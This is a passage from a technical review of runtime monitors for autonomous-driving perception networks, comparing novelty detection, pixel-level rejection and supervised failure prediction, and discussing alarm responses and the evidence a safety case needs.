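| Most familiar 50% | 46.86 | 48.35 | 36.59 |
| Most familiar 25% | 49.38 | 50.52 | 38.36 |

All three networks did better as the filter became stricter. Removing images at random should leave the score about the same, so familiarity helps predict errors.

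However, the gain was small for the number of images discarded. With ResNet-50, filtering out three quarters of the images reduced the gap to a perfect score by about a tenth. Even on the most familiar images, the ResNet-101 network scored only 50.52, whereas a network of the same design scores about 81 on Cityscapes validation images. Mean accuracy, a second measure, did not improve for ResNet-101 or MobileNetV3 when the filter kept a quarter of the images instead of half. The experiment also lacks a comparison with the network's own confidence, so it does not show whether a separate monitor was necessary.

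A filter can work on pixels instead of whole images. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, took three segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes and rejected every pixel whose output looked unusual for its predicted class. They measured this with the Mahalanobis distance,

√((o − μ) S⁻¹ (o − μ)ᵀ)

where o is the network's output for the pixel, and μ and S are the mean and covariance of the outputs for correctly labelled training pixels of that class. The distance takes account of how much each output normally varies. A deviation of 0.05 counts as half a unit in an output with a standard deviation of 0.1, but as five units in one with a standard deviation of 0.01.

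Rejecting more pixels should lower the risk, which Henriksson and colleagues define as one minus the intersection over union of the remaining pixels. It also lowers coverage, the share of labelled pixels that are not rejected. Their example of a safety requirement is a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%. The table gives the coverage at 15% risk.

| Test images | PSPNet | DeepLab, MobileNet | DeepLab, ResNet-101 |
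|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, validation | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, training set | 94.6% | 62.2% | 98.3% |
| KITTI-360, validation set | 86.2% | 46.4% | 93.5% |
| A2D2 | 0.3% | 0.01% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 0.2% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

On the KITTI-360 validation images, which come from another German city, rejection worked well for the best network. Discarding about 6% of the pixels cut its risk from 25% to 15%. On the American images of BDD100K, the best network still had a risk of about 29% when it kept only half of the pixels. The method therefore helped on data that resembled the training data but was nearly useless on less familiar data, where the car would have needed it most. Differences between the datasets may explain some of the failure, since BDD100K has different camera angles and the A2D2 annotators divided some classes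 more finely.

The successful results may also be too favourable, because Henriksson and colleagues scaled the range of thresholds to each test image. They note that a car could not do this while driving. For PSPNet, stricter rejection raised the risk on several datasets because it removed correctly classified pixels and kept misclassified ones. Coverage also counts all pixels equally. Pedestrians usually fill a small part of an image, so a network could keep 95% of the pixels and still reject every pedestrian.

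### Predicting failures instead of novelty

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, conclude from such mismatches that novelty is the wrong target. They argue that developers should judge a monitor by whether it discards wrong predictions, a task they call out-of-model-scope detection. In their experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and the best novelty detector was not always the best at catching errors. They also found that, because a model usually gets some of its training images wrong, removing those images from the monitor's training data produced better monitors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) also targets wrong predictions rather than novelty.

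A supervised failure predictor goes further by training on examples of the model's errors. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran an object detector on labelled photographs and marked each photograph as unsafe if the detector missed at least one person. They trained a second network to recognise the unsafe photographs from the detector's internal features and features from DINO. This network turns each set of features into a vector, and a wide angle between the two vectors signals a likely miss.

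On COCO photographs, this predictor separated safe from unsafe images with an AUROC of 0.93. Three OOD methods fitted only to safe images scored between 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than chance. Most of the people the detector missed were presumably small or partly hidden in otherwise ordinary pictures, so there was little novelty for the OOD methods to find. When the predictor used a threshold meant to flag 5% of safe images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the predictor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The 84.5% excludes people in rejected images, whom a car would still have to avoid.

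The comparison favours the supervised method because it had labels that the OOD detectors lacked. Labels alone do not explain the result, since a simpler supervised network that used only DINO features raised the share to 69.1%. The advantage shrank on truly unfamiliar images. In photographs of bad weather, the share of people found rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%, and on sketches two of the OOD detectors outperformed the failure predictor. None of the images came from a driving dataset.

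*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* tests monitors on VAD, a network that turns camera images into a planned path, using recordings from nuScenes. A frame counts as a failure if the planned path is on average more than two metres from the path that the human driver took over the next three seconds, or if it hits another road user that the human driver avoided. VAD failed in 31% of the frames. The table shows how well monitors with different information predicted these failures.

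| What the monitor uses | How it learns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the front camera's features | Normal-only | 0.500 |
| Novelty of the features for the view from above | Normal-only | 0.526 |
| Internal planning features | Labelled failures | 0.844 |
| Car's motion, driving command and planned path | Labelled failures | 0.900 |
| All of the planning information together | Labelled failures | 0.890 |

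The novelty score was useless for this purpose, although the same kind of score had predicted errors in a lane-mapping network moderately well. When failure was defined only by distance from the human path, predictions from the planner's visible inputs and outputs scored 0.924, compared with 0.868 for the internal probe. A monitor may therefore not need access to the inside of the network.

Part of this success is circular, because the planned path is both an input to the monitor and half of the definition of failure. Results were weaker for failures that depend on information missing from the monitor's inputs. The monitor that used only visible information had an AUROC of 0.818 for predicting contact with the road boundary and 0.703 for predicting passes within a metre of another road user. A high score can also reflect something trivial. The turn command alone predicted errors in direction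 with an AUROC of 0.795, since such errors are rare on straight roads. On sharp bends, where these errors matter, every monitor was close to chance. The recordings also do not react to the planner, so a deviation from the human path may have been harmless.

The high base rate of failures, 31% of frames, helps failure prediction here. When the monitor with visible information rejects the riskiest 20% of frames, the failure rate among the rest falls to 17%, so nearly nine in ten rejected frames were failures. If an event occurs once in 10,000 frames, no detector that rejects 20% of frames could be right that often.

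Liang and colleagues trained their monitors on collisions and traffic violations in a simulator where other cars respond. For three driving networks, the monitors flagged between 30% and 56% of the frames in the two seconds before a failure, and wrongly flagged 5% of other frames. They raised at least one alarm before 50% to 73% of the failures. This second result is harder to interpret because two seconds contain 40 frames at 20 frames a second, and a monitor that flagged a random 5% of frames would raise at least one alarm in 87% of such periods. Real alarms come in runs, which lowers that figure, but the share of failures with an alarm means little without a comparison to random alarms that come in similar runs. *RESCUE* compared alarms with random ones for robots and found that, in one setting, the timing of a monitor's alarms was no better than chance.

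Supervised failure prediction learns only from errors that somebody could identify, which come from labelled data or simulated crashes. If neither includes an overturned trailer, the predictor has no example of how the model fails on one. Novelty detection doesn't need such examples, which is a reason to keep it alongside failure prediction even though it detects ordinary errors poorly.

### What can follow an alarm

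The least disruptive useful response to an alarm is to slow down. At a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, slowing from 50 to 40 km/h cuts a car's braking distance by more than a third, from 12 metres to about 8, and adds a few seconds to the trip. A false alarm does similarly little harm if the vehicle responds by keeping a larger distance from the unknown object. *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025) describes such a margin as the standard approach, because nobody knows how an unknown object will behave.

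Whether a response pays off depends on the share p of alarms that are true. If the response avoids an average harm L after a true alarm and causes an average harm c after a false one, it is worthwhile when

pL > (1 − p)c

With one true alarm in 600, L must be about 600 times c. Easing off the accelerator may meet this condition when a collision is possible. An emergency stop on a motorway probably does not, because a vehicle behind could hit the car. With one true alarm in eight, L needs to be only about seven times c.

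A safe stop also takes time and depends on perception. The monitors of Liang and colleagues warned of failures 0.7 to 1.2 seconds ahead on average, counting missed failures as zero. At 50 km/h, a car travels 10 to 17 metres in that time. The longer distance is enough for a hard stop, but a gentle one at 2 metres per second squared takes 48 metres. The car must also find somewhere to stop, often using the same cameras whose reliability is now in doubt. Hodge and colleagues describe systems that use large pretrained models to plan a fallback manoeuvre on the spot. One of them, FORTRESS, treats a manoeuvre as safe if it is not close to a known failure, which gives limited reassurance in a new situation.

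Earlier alarms are not always better. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) varied how many steps ahead a monitor checked for trouble. One or two steps left too little time to react. Four steps gave what the study considers the best compromise, but still led to a false rejection rate of 8% and an average of 1.5 fallbacks on fault-free drives. In *RESCUE*, every monitor raised its alarm too late for a rescue in more than half of the episodes where this could be measured. The chance of a rescue had often disappeared early on, so the monitor was not always the cause.

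The car can also ask a person for help. If every car had six false episodes an hour, a remote operator responsible for 20 cars would receive an average of one call every 30 seconds. Zimmermann and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to alarms because so many are harmless.

Remote help can fail even when the car asks the right question. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped behind a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to preliminary findings from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car asked a remote assistant whether the bus had active signals, the assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. Claims Journal's *US Opens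 Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. A school bus is a familiar object, and the findings do not mention a novelty detector, but the case shows that a developer who counts on remote help has to include the assistant's error rate in the calculation.

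Storing the scene for later is the response that tolerates false alarms best, because a false alarm only uses storage and some of a labeller's time. Shoeb and colleagues built a system that collects the unknown objects the detector flags and groups similar ones together. A person can then search the collection with text such as "e-scooter" or with an example image, and choose which objects the perception model should learn. The system adds a small new part to the network for each chosen class and leaves the existing parts unchanged, so the developer does not have to retrain and recheck everything the network already does.

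The detector has to stop flagging a class once the network has learned it. Its score for a pixel is

log(p_out / max(p_in, p_class))

where p_out and p_in are the densities of the pixel's features among unknown and among familiar objects, and p_class is the support from the best-matching known class. If p_out is 0.6 and the other two are 0.1, the score is log 6, or 1.8. If a new e-scooter class then gives the pixel a p_class of 0.9, the score falls to −0.4 and the alarm stops. The system found most unfamiliar objects in one set of street videos, with an F1 of 0.80, but did much worse in another, with 0.54. Objects that the detector misses never reach the collection, so the perception model cannot learn them this way.

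### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. Hodge and colleagues explain that developers first set safety requirements for the whole vehicle, then use them to derive requirements for each learned component. Developers have to keep the case valid after launch, so it also needs a plan for alarms. The plan sets out the immediate response, who assesses the cause, and when to retrain the model and the detector or revise the ODD.

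Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who use "OOD" to mean "unsafe" or treat high accuracy as proof of safety. At ten frames a second, a monitor that is right 99% of the time is wrong on 360 frames an hour. They also note that most OOD research studies only the learned component, not how its errors affect the vehicle's behaviour.

For the detector itself, the case needs the false alarm rate and the detection rate at the same threshold. AUROC gives neither, because it isn't tied to a threshold. Both rates need a unit and a set of conditions. For example, a usable requirement might be that the detector raises no more than one false alarm in ten hours of driving within the ODD and, in daylight, flags at least 90% of pieces of lost cargo above a certain size while the car can still stop. The developer has to fix the threshold before measuring both rates on new drives.

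If a detector raised one false alarm every ten hours on average, it would have only a 5% chance of running for 30 hours without one. Thirty hours without a false alarm would therefore support the first half of the requirement with 95% confidence. To support a 90% detection rate with the same confidence, the detector would have to find 29 independent objects in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. A 99% rate would require 299. The obstacle track of SegmentMeIfYouCan has 31 different obstacles, so even a perfect result on it would support a detection rate of only about 90%, and only for obstacles of the same kind.

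The developer also has to show that the response works. Liang and colleagues say that their monitor would need validation in its intended ODD, including what the car does after an alert, and that certification would require separate evidence. Henriksson and colleagues similarly note that rejecting a pixel's prediction does not remove the hazard, so the car still has to drive more cautiously. They recommend restricting the ODD to exclude conditions where neither better training nor a monitor reduces the risk enough.
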